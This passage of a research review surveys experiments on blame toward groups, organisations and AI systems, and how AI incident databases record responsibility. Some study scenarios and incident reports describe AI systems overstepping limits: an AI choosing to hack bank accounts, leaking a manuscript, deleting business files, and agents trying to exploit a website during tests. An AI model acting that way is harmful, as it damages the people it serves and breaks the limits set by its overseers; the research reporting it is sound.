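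Participants also wanted more punishment for a group member than for a lone actor when the act was neutral, which doesn't fit this account. Nobody had meant or done any harm, so there was nothing to discount. The difference was larger than in any of the other three cases, and the researchers had not predicted it and do not explain it.

A second pair of experiments looked at offences without a victim. If leniency towards group members comes from dividing up a harm, it should disappear for these offences. In Experiment 2a, 752 people in the United States and Britain judged harmful acts, such as deliberately breaking somebody's leg, and "purity" violations, such as a sexual act at a dead singer's grave. The main analysis did not support the prediction. Group members received about three points less punishment on a 100-point scale, and the reduction was similar for both kinds of offence.

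The researchers suspected that people's answers about one kind of offence had influenced their answers about the other, so they analysed only the answers about the kind each person had judged first. In those answers, leniency was six points for harmful acts and a non-significant two points for purity violations. However, they had not planned this analysis in advance, and the difference between the two figures was not significant either. In Experiment 2b, which they did plan in advance, 479 people judged only purity violations and showed no significant leniency, but there were no harmful acts for comparison. The main evidence for discounted causation is therefore the contrast between accidents and failed attempts in Experiment 1.

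Three culprits who each receive slightly less punishment than a lone culprit may still receive more between them, so diffusion of punishment does not mean that a group is punished less in total. The experiment doesn't show whether the total is lower or higher, because participants rated only one character.

The stories were also deliberately vague about whether the harm required everyone's help. According to Keshmirian and colleagues, earlier research generally finds that people hold contributors more responsible when a harm needed all of them than when any one of them could have caused it alone. All three steps in the benefits case were necessary, so people might discount the vendor's part less than they did Stacey's.

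### More blame for the organisation

The vendor is also a company, and people seem to judge companies more harshly than individuals. *We're Willing to Excuse Bad People But Not Bad Companies* (Binns, 2020), written for Stanford's business school, describes six experiments by Arthur Jago and Jeffrey Pfeffer. They gave participants short, news-like accounts of misconduct and varied whether a person or an organisation had committed it. In one experiment, 825 people from several countries rated ten acts, including lying about a rival and failing to pay taxes, and judged organisations more unethical than individuals for the same acts.

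Participants also believed that organisations had caused more harm, even when the harm was identical. Pfeffer's explanation is that organisations often have more power, so people think organisations have more choice about what they do and more responsibility for it.

The type of organisation mattered too. A sample of 506 American adults judged companies more harshly than individuals, family businesses and government agencies, but no more harshly than nonprofits. If this carries over to software, the public might condemn the vendor more than the town for the same mistake, even though the town stopped the payments.

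People also blame a group for a decision its members opposed, as with the three officials whose votes approved a tool none of them wanted. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, gave 411 people a similar story about a company board. The board's three named members either supported or opposed a profitable programme, but a fixed procedure kept their personal views from affecting the decision. The programme went ahead and, depending on the version, harmed or helped the environment. Participants then rated from 0 to 8 how much blame or praise the board and its members deserved.

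When the programme did harm, the average blame was 7.5 for the board and 6.6 for its members. Across both the harmful and helpful versions, the members' opposition lowered their average rating from 5.9 to 5.2, but the board's stayed at 6.2. So participants do not seem to have worked out the board's blame by adding up the members' shares.

List and Pettit think people should treat some groups this way, though Michael and Szigeti acknowledge that ordinary people may be mistaken. Participants also kept blaming members who had tried to stop the programme and had no say in the outcome, which is harder to defend.

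*Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation* (El Zein, Seikus and colleagues, 2020) found that participants punished groups and individuals equally when they had to give up points in a game to do so, rather than just rate people in a story. The 150 participants played two games in which somebody divides ten points with a receiver. In the ultimatum game, the receiver can reject the offer, and then nobody gets anything. In the other game, an onlooker with five points can spend one of them to cut the proposer's takings by 30%. Participants believed that each offer came from one person or was the average of three people's offers, but a computer had generated them all.

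Participants punished groups as often as individuals. They took longer to decide about groups, but only when the offer was made to them. When they divided the points themselves, they offered less as part of a group than alone, and the difference came from those who were less generous to begin with.

El Zein and colleagues suggest that two opposite tendencies may have cancelled out. People may have wanted to go easier on a group because its members shared responsibility, but punishing a group was also more effective, because one punishment took points from three people. They also reanalysed an earlier game in which four players paid into a common pot and could then spend points to punish one another. The more players who contributed too little, the less likely people were to punish anybody.

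These results conflict less than they seem, because the researchers asked about different targets. Keshmirian and colleagues asked about one member of a group, Jago and Pfeffer asked about the organisation as a unit, and El Zein and colleagues let participants punish three people with a single decision. Someone can consistently think each engineer at the vendor deserves a little blame and the vendor deserves a lot. Michael and Szigeti's participants judged both a board and its members, and their answers roughly fit this pattern.

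This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it directly. A direct test would present the same act as the work of a lone person, a group member and an organisation. The three friends on a cliff also have little in common with a company. If the explanation is right, an incident report that names the vendor might provoke a stronger reaction than one that lists the six employees who worked on the wage estimate, even if both describe the same events.

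### When a group looks like one thing

Psychologists use the word *entitativity* for the degree to which people see a group as a single thing rather than just a collection of individuals. A group tends to have more of it when its members resemble one another, interact often or share goals, so a football team has more entitativity than a queue at a bus stop.

*Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested how entitativity, the degree to which a group seems like a single unit, affects whom people regard as capable of acting. The researchers gave 117 students in the Tokyo area descriptions of a university club and a food company. In one version, the company's departments worked together and employees kept one another informed. In the other, the departments worked separately and employees knew little about each other's jobs. The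 students then rated the *agency* of the company and of its employees, meaning their capacity to plan, decide and control themselves.

On a five-point scale, the close-knit company scored 3.9 for agency and the loose one 2.6. Employees were rated slightly lower in the close-knit company (3.4) than in the loose one (3.6), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was clearer for the club, whose members scored 3.4 when it was close-knit and 3.9 when it was loose. The psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young had earlier found a similar trade-off. Tanibe and colleagues suggest that one agent is enough to explain an action, so people who have already attributed the action to the group pay less attention to its members.

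The students also credited the close-knit groups with more capacity for emotions such as fear and joy, but in this case they did not credit the members with less. Tanibe and colleagues did not ask about blame or punishment, although other research links agency to moral responsibility.

Pereira and van Prooijen (2018), in *Why we sometimes punish the innocent*, did measure support for punishment. In their first experiment, 203 people read about teenagers at a summer camp. In some versions, one known teenager vandalised a nearby village. In others, two members of a group did it and nobody could identify them. Participants rated their support for penalties such as community service on a seven-point scale:

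| Whom the penalty would fall on | Average support |
|---|---|
| The known vandal | 5.6 |
| The whole group, if they were friends from one sports team | 4.8 |
| The whole group, if they had been strangers | 4.2 |
| A teenager who had done nothing wrong | 2.2 |

This experiment comes closest to an incident with no identifiable culprit. People supported punishment even when they did not know who was guilty, and more so when the group was close-knit. They were more willing to punish a known individual. It is unclear whether this was because the vandals in the group versions were anonymous or because the penalty would also fall on innocent teenagers.

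Two further experiments, one involving a rude gesture in a laboratory and the other plagiarism in a group assignment, also found more support for punishing close-knit groups. The laboratory experiment had only 62 students, and the difference barely reached statistical significance. All three experiments used sports teams as the close-knit groups, so Pereira and van Prooijen concede that a dislike of sporty young people could have contributed. Participants only said what they would support and did not have to punish anyone.

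AI supply chains are rarely as close-knit as a company can be, and the one in the benefits case is not close-knit. These experiments did not test whether people judge supply chains as they judge clubs and companies. If people do, they will not readily treat the whole chain as a wrongdoer, and may look for one organisation within it that seems unified enough to blame. They could choose the vendor or the council, even if the other was more careless.

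### Naming the wrongdoer

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the death of a particular person moves people more than a "statistical" death. The *identifiability effect* extends this idea to wrongdoers. People may react more strongly to a specific wrongdoer than to an unspecified one.

Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, found that people punished identified wrongdoers more than equivalent unidentified ones, even when the identification revealed nothing meaningful about the person. Participants also reported more anger at identified wrongdoers, and this anger statistically accounted for the difference in punishment. Blanke and Twardawski, in *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, describe this experiment as a game in which participants could spend their own money to reduce the payout of a teammate who had treated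 them unfairly.

"Unidentified" has a narrow meaning here. Participants knew that a particular teammate had treated them badly, and they could punish that person. The experiment is therefore a better guide to withholding a name from a report than to incidents in which no one knows who was responsible.

Later research suggests that the effect can reverse. In a 2011 study by Tehila Kogut, which Blanke and Twardawski summarise, participants who took the victim's perspective wanted to punish an identified offender more than an unidentified one, while those who took the offender's perspective wanted to punish the identified offender less. In a second study, Kogut did not ask participants to take either side, and they were again more lenient towards the identified offender. Other researchers found similar leniency among uninvolved people who judged minor offences, such as littering, or accusations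 of sexual harassment.

Blanke and Twardawski think the punisher's role explains the disagreement. Victims focus on the harm they suffered, so a name or face gives their anger a target. Uninvolved people pay more attention to the offender's reasons, and knowing something about the offender may make them more sympathetic. In the benefits case, naming the responsible official might make the household angrier and newspaper readers more forgiving.

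To test this idea, Blanke and Twardawski planned an online experiment with 1,000 people. Participants would read that a thief steals a backpack while its owner is locking a bicycle, and that the police soon catch the thief. They would imagine being either the victim or an uninvolved person, and half would also see the thief's name, age and photograph.

The study is a *registered report*, which means that reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect any data. Conry-Murray (2024), in *Punishing Offenders*, recommended accepting the plan in September 2024. Blanke and Twardawski do not appear to have published the final results since. In their manuscript's results section, identification makes no significant difference, but they simulated those data to illustrate the analysis, so the result is not evidence against the effect.

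The original effect for victims is also in doubt. Blanke and Twardawski cite a 2024 reanalysis by Maximilian Maier and colleagues, who found moderate evidence of publication bias and strong evidence of no average effect. Gilad Feldman, a reviewer of the backpack study, had hoped to find a solid phenomenon in this field but became more sceptical after his team's replications failed. These doubts are a reason to be cautious about the findings on wrongdoers, which rest on fewer studies, but they do not directly refute those findings.

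Naming an individual might protect an organisation. In Binns's article, Pfeffer hypothetically advises an organisation in trouble to identify a few guilty employees, because people tend to blame individuals less than companies. The advice might work even better if onlookers are also more lenient towards people they can identify.

Michael and Szigeti's experiments give some reason to doubt it. In one version of their story, a named chairman announced the board's harmful decision, and 78% of participants still thought the board had harmed the environment intentionally, compared with 76% in a similar version without the chairman. But the chairman only announced the decision, whereas a caseworker who failed to override a warning flag looks much more like the cause of the harm. A town that named the caseworker might calm its newspaper readers while directing the household's anger at someone who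 had little control over the system.

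## Experiments on how people judge harm involving AI

The wrongdoers in those experiments were people, alone or in groups. In the benefits case, a model caused part of the harm by misreading a payslip, and people may react differently when software makes the mistake.

Researchers have measured at least four reactions. *Outrage* is how angry people feel, and *blame* is how much fault they assign to somebody. *Liability* is whether they think the law should hold somebody responsible for the harm, usually by making them pay. A *demand for action* is wanting an apology, an audit or a repair. People can have one reaction without another, as when a juror awards damages without feeling angry or a household is furious without knowing whom to blame. Reporting probably depends most on the demand for action, which few of these experiments measured.

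### The algorithmic outrage deficit

Amazon once developed a program to screen job applications, and dropped it when it turned out to mark down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) based experiments on this case in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In eight main studies with 3,978 participants, they found that discrimination by an algorithm provokes less moral outrage than the same discrimination by a person, an effect they call the *algorithmic outrage deficit*.

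In one experiment, 770 Americans read that a technology company hired almost no women because the first stage of its screening gave women lower ratings. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had given the ratings, and others that a self-learning algorithm had. They then rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination from 0 to 100. The average was 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. The first 240 people had shown no significant difference, so the researchers registered a plan for a larger sample and recruited about 560 more. In five further experiments, on discrimination by race, age and gender, participants were also less outraged when the discrimination came from an algorithm. The difference ranged from about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small, to four-fifths, which is large.

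Bigman and colleagues think the deficit arises because people don't see algorithms as prejudiced. Participants rated the algorithm as less prejudiced than the specialist (59 against 75), and this statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage. In a stronger test, some participants learned who had written the algorithm. Outrage averaged 5.8 out of 7, about the same as for a human, when the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, and 5.0 when they worked for a company founded by women that paid men and women equally. However, participants saw an algorithm described as humanlike as more prejudiced but were no more outraged, so perceived prejudice cannot be the only influence.

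If this explanation is right, the outrage deficit may be smaller for harms that don't make people wonder about motive. Few people would suspect that a clerk misread a payslip out of dislike for the household, so outrage may drop less when software makes the same error.

### Outrage at the act and judgements of the company

People who are less outraged by an act may still be angry with the company behind it. Bigman and colleagues measured several reactions in separate experiments:

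| What participants judged (0–100) | Human discriminated | Algorithm discriminated | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination | 73 | 61 | Yes |
| Outrage at the company | 60 | 65 | No |
| Blame, punishment and anger towards the company | 60 | 54 | Yes |
| The company's liability for intentional discrimination | 67 | 49 | Yes |

People were no less outraged at the company when it used an algorithm instead of a human specialist, apparently because they disliked the algorithm from the start. In that experiment, 458 participants rated their outrage at the company after learning how it screened applicants and again after learning about the discrimination. Their first ratings were higher for the company with the algorithm (24) than for the company with the human specialist (11). Learning about the discrimination then raised outrage less at the company with the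 algorithm, so the final ratings of the two companies were about the same.

The liability result seems most useful to a company that wants to avoid paying, but the researchers had told the 225 participants, all men, that the lawsuit required proof of intentional prejudice. Participants who doubted that an algorithm could be prejudiced had good reason to doubt that the case met that requirement. They might still have held the company liable for carelessness, which the researchers did not ask about.

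Only one of the eight studies measured what action people wanted. In it, 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms imagined that either a colleague or a program had discriminated against women at their own company. They were slightly less outraged by the program than by the colleague (6.2 versus 6.6 out of 7). There was no significant difference in how much they wanted a public apology, an internal audit or an effort to hire more women, though a study of this size could easily miss a small difference.

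The deficit was larger among Norwegians who said they knew more about AI, and absent among those who said they knew little. This could matter for reporting, because the engineers best able to recognise a fault may also be the least angry about it.

Bigman and colleagues warn that people's reduced defences against injustice could let algorithmic discrimination go "unnoticed and unopposed". Their participants felt less outrage, which supports the first step of this argument, but the researchers did not test whether people would complain less often.

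### The same question in public services

People may expect more of public organisations than of technology companies. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human.

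This agrees with Bigman and colleagues' result for outrage at the company, but not with their results for blame and liability. It does not contradict the outrage deficit, because people can be less angry about an act and still hold the organisation fully responsible for it. The two teams studied different countries and kinds of organisation, so it is hard to say what explains the disagreement.

The Dutch participants did assign a public body more responsibility for algorithms it had developed itself than for those that came from outside. Buying the benefits tool from a vendor might therefore protect a town's reputation more than merely using software would. This is partly fair, since a vendor that sells a faulty tool deserves some of the blame. But the households have probably never heard of the vendor, and if they excuse the town without blaming anyone else, nobody may face pressure to fix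 the tool.

### A person, a company and a robot

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared a human, a group agent and an AI system. They gave 513 Americans a story in which "Jarvis" manages a farming company's potato fields. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, and either knows this or doesn't. Then either a dry season leaves many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

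Participants considered the act about equally wrong whoever did it. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, unlike the participants in Jago and Pfeffer's experiments, who judged companies more harshly. They blamed the robot somewhat less in most versions, although they were just as willing to say that it knew about the pollution. When they had the option of saying that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, they generally did not choose it.

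Stuart and Kneer also found, unexpectedly, that participants blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when it did no harm. They call this the *inverse outcome effect* and suggest that people sense a danger in blaming a robot for serious harm, because doing so could excuse the humans responsible. This is plausible, but participants rated only Jarvis and not the farming company that used it, so the experiment cannot show whether blame shifted to the company. The effect was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and just short of significance when it did not.

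### When the operator does less

*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) compared how people assign blame when human drivers and soldiers cause harm and when self-driving cars and robot soldiers cause the same harm. Participants blamed a human driver or soldier more than someone who used a self-driving car or sent a robot to fight instead. When the human was less involved, or did not know about the programming that led to the harm, participants shifted more blame to the manufacturer and the technology company's executives.

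The pattern was the same whether participants rated each party separately or divided a fixed total of blame among them. People can therefore trace responsibility up a supply chain to an organisation, but the stories in these experiments explained how little the operator had done. In the cases Elish used to develop the idea of moral crumple zones, the public often learned this late or not at all.

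*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with about 690 British and American participants. Participants considered a scenario in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and steals money. They rated, from 0 to 100, how far the user, the AI and the developer had each caused the loss and how much blame each deserved.

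The ratings depended heavily on who chose to break the law. When the user ordered the AI to hack the accounts, participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the user only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, the user received 50 and the AI 74. The ratings barely changed when the AI also decided for itself to seek money. Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that the AI asked for money and the human chose to hack. Participants gave the human about 94 points and the AI about 25. People seem to excuse an AI for acting on a human's instruction more than they excuse a human for acting on an AI's.

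Adding the developer reduced ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants judged the developer about the same in both versions, so a company that avoids looking for risks may gain little sympathy by saying it didn't know about them. This is encouraging for reporting, because a rule that punished only known risks would reward companies for not looking for them.

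Participants also blamed the user less when the AI was divided into parts. In the fifth study, a language model planned the theft and a separate tool carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same. An incident report that described the payslip model, the vendor's flag and the automatic stop as three separate systems could similarly make the town look less responsible. However, the figure of 50 came from the second study, whose participants the researchers had recruited separately, so differences between the two samples may explain some of the drop.

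### When nobody knows who made the mistake

Participants in the hacking stories knew exactly what each party had done, which investigators rarely know at the start. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested what people assume when they don't know who did what. In four studies with 1,801 participants, a team of either two humans or a human and an AI system processed bank loans and made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing indicated which member had caused the mistake. Participants rated one human member's responsibility on a 100-point scale.

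They consistently assigned more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI:

| Study | Whose responsibility | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One's own | 41 | 48 |
| 2, serious harm | Another person's | 51 | 66 |
| 2, minor harm | Another person's | 54 | 65 |
| 3 | One's own | 48 | 59 |
| 4 | Another person's | 55 | 64 |
| 4 | One's own | 45 | 56 |

Participants took more responsibility themselves, which is surprising because people usually prefer to blame somebody else for a failure. In their second study, Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived autonomy explained this effect. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to choose what it did, so they assigned more responsibility to the human who could have questioned or overruled it. Beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not explain the difference. The researchers did not preregister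 the studies, and all four concerned bank loans, so the effect needs testing in other settings.

Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more than the user when the AI had chosen the crime, whereas these participants shifted responsibility to the human. The results are compatible if people blame whoever seems to have been free to decide. That was clearly the AI in the hacking story. When the story leaves unclear who decided, people seem to assume it was the human.

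This makes the caseworker in the benefits case more likely to become a moral crumple zone. Caseworkers may also suspect that they are at fault. One who thinks "I should have caught that" might restore the payment and apologise to the household without ever mentioning the software.

### What mock jurors do with the AI's share

Courts have to assign fault to somebody who can pay, and an AI system cannot be a defendant under current American law. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to any blame that jurors would otherwise place on the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. In one, an editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaks it. In another, an AI system deletes business files from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups.

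The mock jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI system, its user and the AI itself. The paper calls the company the "deployer", but in the benefits case the company would correspond to the vendor and the user to the town. Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault at least once. The researchers then told all the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

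Three jurors gave identical first answers in the manuscript case, but did different things with the AI's 15%:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the fault to the company. Juror B increased everyone's share roughly in proportion. Juror C moved fault towards the victim and the user, and left the company with less than it had at the start.

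Nguyen and colleagues use the term *blame leakage* for fault that ends up with the victim or user instead of the company. How common it is depends on what counts as leakage. If the company should have absorbed the AI's whole share, as juror A thought, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgements (73%), and the victim's share grew in 40 of them. If a proportional increase like juror B's doesn't count, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgements (27%), and the victim received some of it in 13.

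The 27% is better evidence that jurors turned against the victim or user, because juror B may only have been doing arithmetic. Juror B's answer would still cost the victim money, because in most American states a victim's own fault reduces the award. If the author had lost $100,000, juror A's answer would leave $90,000, juror B's $88,000 and juror C's $75,000. Under the older rule of *contributory negligence*, a victim with any fault receives nothing.

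These percentages warrant caution. No comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may be ordinary second thoughts. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately wrote cases in which the victim had been somewhat careless. Jurors would have much less reason to blame a household that sent in a correct payslip. The participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors discuss a case together.

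The last stage of the experiment tested whether jurors would change their findings of fault to get the victim more money. Some learned about rules with a cutoff, such as one that denies any compensation to a victim who is at least 50% at fault, and a live calculator showed them what each party would pay. Only 10 of 258 judgements moved across the relevant cutoff, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned only about rules without one. The combined analysis did find a small shift of about four percentage points in the victim's favour. Jurors who crossed a cutoff and explained why cited the facts and did not mention the money.

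Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest joint and several liability for companies and users whose carelessness with generative AI causes harm. If jurors shifted blame to a user who could not pay, the victim could still collect the full award from a careless company. The rule would not make up for blame shifted to the victim, because that reduces the award itself.

### Blame as evidence of what failed

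In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict. They alleged that it denied care doctors had approved, and that the company knew 90% of these denials were wrong but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every decision. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) uses the case to argue that institutions should treat public blame of an AI system as evidence of what failed.

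Scholars, Nissenbaum among them, have often treated such blame as scapegoating. Killoran and Park agree that AI systems cannot be morally responsible. But they think complaints about them contain information, and sort these complaints into three kinds:

- *Ignorance*: people say they don't understand how the system reached its decision, which suggests that its makers or operators explained too little.
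- *Diminished control*: people say that the system overruled them or that they could not intervene, which suggests that it took too much authority away from humans.
- *Condemnation*: people say that the system did something no system should do, which suggests that its design or use broke a shared moral or safety standard.

In the benefits case, a household might say that nobody could explain why its money stopped. A caseworker might say that they could not restart the payment in the software, and a neighbour might say that no computer should be able to take away somebody's rent money. None of them identifies a culprit, but an investigator who heard all three would know to check how stopped payments are explained, how caseworkers can override the software, and the decision to stop payments automatically. This is the idea's main attraction when no wrongdoer can be identified.

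Killoran and Park worry that blaming the AI shields the institution, and warn that companies can use "the algorithm made the decision" as a defence. They therefore treat public blame as a guide to the people whose decisions shaped the system rather than as a verdict on the system.

The experiments suggest that AI shields organisations from blame less than people fear, at least when the public knows the facts. Dutch citizens held public bodies fully responsible for discrimination by algorithms, and McManus and colleagues' participants moved blame up to manufacturers and executives. But organisations may still escape some blame when they buy software from outside, when liability depends on prejudice, or when jurors assign the AI's share of fault to the victim.

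An institution can also protect itself by attributing decisions to its staff rather than to an algorithm, as UnitedHealth does in its defence. If Nyilasy and colleagues are right, the public may readily accept this explanation when it isn't clear who made a mistake.

It also matters who interprets the complaints. The town hall might decide that households who don't understand the tool need a clearer leaflet. That would address the complaint, but the tool would still treat back-payments as wages. Someone outside the town and the vendor would have less reason to settle for a leaflet.

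Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece, and they have not tested whether their three kinds of complaint match what went wrong. This could be tested on incidents whose causes investigators have already established. Researchers who did not know the causes would sort the original complaints, and others would check whether the categories predicted the findings. A match would justify using complaints to decide where an investigation should start.

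Even then, the content of the complaints would be a better guide than their number or anger. People who don't know that software made a decision cannot blame the software, and Bigman and colleagues' participants were less outraged by an algorithm than by a person who did the same thing. An authority that dealt with the angriest complaints first might investigate one prejudiced official before a tool that was stopping payments in 20 towns.

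## What public incident databases record about responsibility

Two of the best-known public databases of AI incidents consist mostly of news stories, so a complaint to a town hall is unlikely to appear in them unless somebody, usually a journalist, makes it public. The databases are better evidence of which failures people heard about, and who was named, than of how often AI fails.

### From news story to record

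Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database because companies kept repeating the same mistakes with AI. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) dates the work to late 2018 and cites aviation and nuclear power as models. Anyone can submit a news article or other public document, and editors decide whether it belongs. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the editors' working definition of an incident, which includes near misses and alleged harms.

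In the AI Incident Database, each incident has a number that links all the reports about it. In the database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), McGregor explained that incidents were deliberately left untitled because descriptions change as people learn more, and because companies and non-profits would have struggled to agree on the wording. Incidents now have titles, most of them hedged with "allegedly" or "reportedly".

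By mid-November 2026, entries on the front page of the AI Incident Database had numbers as high as 1828. The highest number in Daniel Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for the three months to January 2026 was 1361.

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-monitoring service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither, and write the entry's details from three articles. The OECD does not check the articles' accuracy and acknowledges that the monitor probably includes only some of the world's incidents.

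In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. But the total includes events in which nothing had gone wrong yet. For example, in an entry for 2 December, the monitor's software labelled Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity a hazard.

### Naming someone nobody has found

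The AI Incident Database has separate fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the parties allegedly harmed. The word "alleged" lets editors name a company without deciding whether it was at fault. Entries on the OECD's public list give the industry, the type of harm and the kinds of people affected, such as "workers" or "children", but have no separate fields for the developer or deployer. A company's name appears only in the title or text, if at all.

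When nobody knows who was behind an incident, the editors enter a description instead of a name. In 2025, somebody used a fake video and invented news articles to make it look as if Guernsey's chief minister, Lindsay de Sausmarez, was promoting an investment scheme. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown generative AI tools* page gives the deployer as "Scammers impersonating Lindsay de Sausmarez" and one of the developers as "Deepfake technology developers". The harmed parties include the minister and the general public of Guernsey. A reader in Jersey could still learn about the scam from this entry. But a program that counted records naming a developer would include it, unless somebody had first cleaned the data.

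Two entries from November 2026 are incomplete in other ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported that AI agents had tried to exploit weaknesses in its website during tests by a firm called Trajectory Labs. Epoch named the firm but not the models or their developers, because it had not verified which ones were involved. In the Japanese city of Toyooka, a self-driving bus on a passenger trial swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. The city published the time, the place and the number of passengers, and said the cause was unknown. Both organisations published what they knew, and the editors could add the rest later.

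### Who responded to 962 incidents

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, used the database to study what happens after AI causes harm. They downloaded it in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and sorted the incidents by who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged at least one report as a "response", and grouped similar incidents to see which kinds drew a response.

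Of the 962 incidents, 39% harmed members of the public going about ordinary life, for example walking down a street or applying to a government office. Users of the system were harmed in 35%, and vulnerable people in 34%. These groups overlap, and the households in the benefits case would probably count as both members of the public and vulnerable people.

The paper's percentages have several different bases:

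| Finding | Figure | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and deployer both known | 71.5% | 962 incidents |
| Developer and deployer the same organisation | Almost 45% | 962 incidents |
| Developer and deployer both unknown | 9.4% (about 90) | 962 incidents |
| Deepfakes | 80% (about 72) | The 90 or so incidents with both unknown |
| Reports tagged as responses | 3.4% (163) | 4,743 reports |
| Incidents with a tagged response | 5% (48) | 962 incidents |
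| Developer and deployer both unknown | 29% (14) | The 48 incidents with a tagged response |
| Official statements by a developer or deployer | 3% (5) | The 163 tagged reports |

The editors began tagging responses in 2023, hoping that developers and deployers would explain what had gone wrong. Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements from developers or deployers. (The paper once gives the total as 64, but its other figures fit 163.) One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another came from the company whose security robot had run into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. According to Richards and colleagues, the companies promised to learn from their mistakes but did not say what they had learned.

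Some of the other tagged reports included companies' remarks to journalists or regulators, in which the companies often blamed someone else in the supply chain. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. After researchers found high error rates in a tool that predicts sepsis, a spokesperson for the developer pointed out that hospitals could adjust it themselves.

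The rest came from people who were not responsible, such as victims, parents and legislators. Richards and colleagues don't give an exact share for this group, but it was probably most of the total. Twenty-three incidents had more than one tagged report. They accounted for 138 of the 163 tagged reports, and each included reactions from outsiders.

#### A strong reaction without a culprit

In October 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that AI-generated nude images of its female students had circulated over the summer. The police investigated but recovered no images, so it was hard to trace whoever had made them. The database lists neither a developer nor a deployer for the incident, yet the entry has 21 tagged responses.

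First, one parent wrote a letter urging others to demand more from the school. The school then taught students about the misuse of AI, and the local council publicly acknowledged the incident. A 14-year-old student who said she was one of more than 30 victims started a charity and lobbied in Washington with her mother. New Jersey committed to drafting a law against such images, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill.

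Nobody in this story needed to know who had made the images. The parents could take their demands to the school, which was able to act even though it had done nothing wrong. The student and her mother also complained that victims had no legal recourse, and Richards and colleagues think this powerlessness helped move people to act. Someone harmed by a known company can sue it or complain to a regulator, but someone with no defendant may have little choice but to campaign for a new law.

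Known companies often faced less pressure. Richards and colleagues identified 174 incidents in which a large technology company had built and deployed a system that harmed its users. Only seven incidents in which a system harmed users and had the same developer and deployer had any tagged response. In three, authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data protection law. The other responses were mostly minor, such as a statement or the temporary removal of a feature. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay offended its users, but opened an inquiry within a month of a later incident in which the company harmed another organisation.

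Government systems drew even fewer responses. By the paper's percentages, the database had roughly 95 incidents in which a government body harmed the public with a system from a known outside developer, and about a third involved the police. The benefits case belongs in this group. Richards and colleagues found only one tagged response in this group, which described changes to the Detroit police's use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

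### Does a missing culprit cause the reaction?

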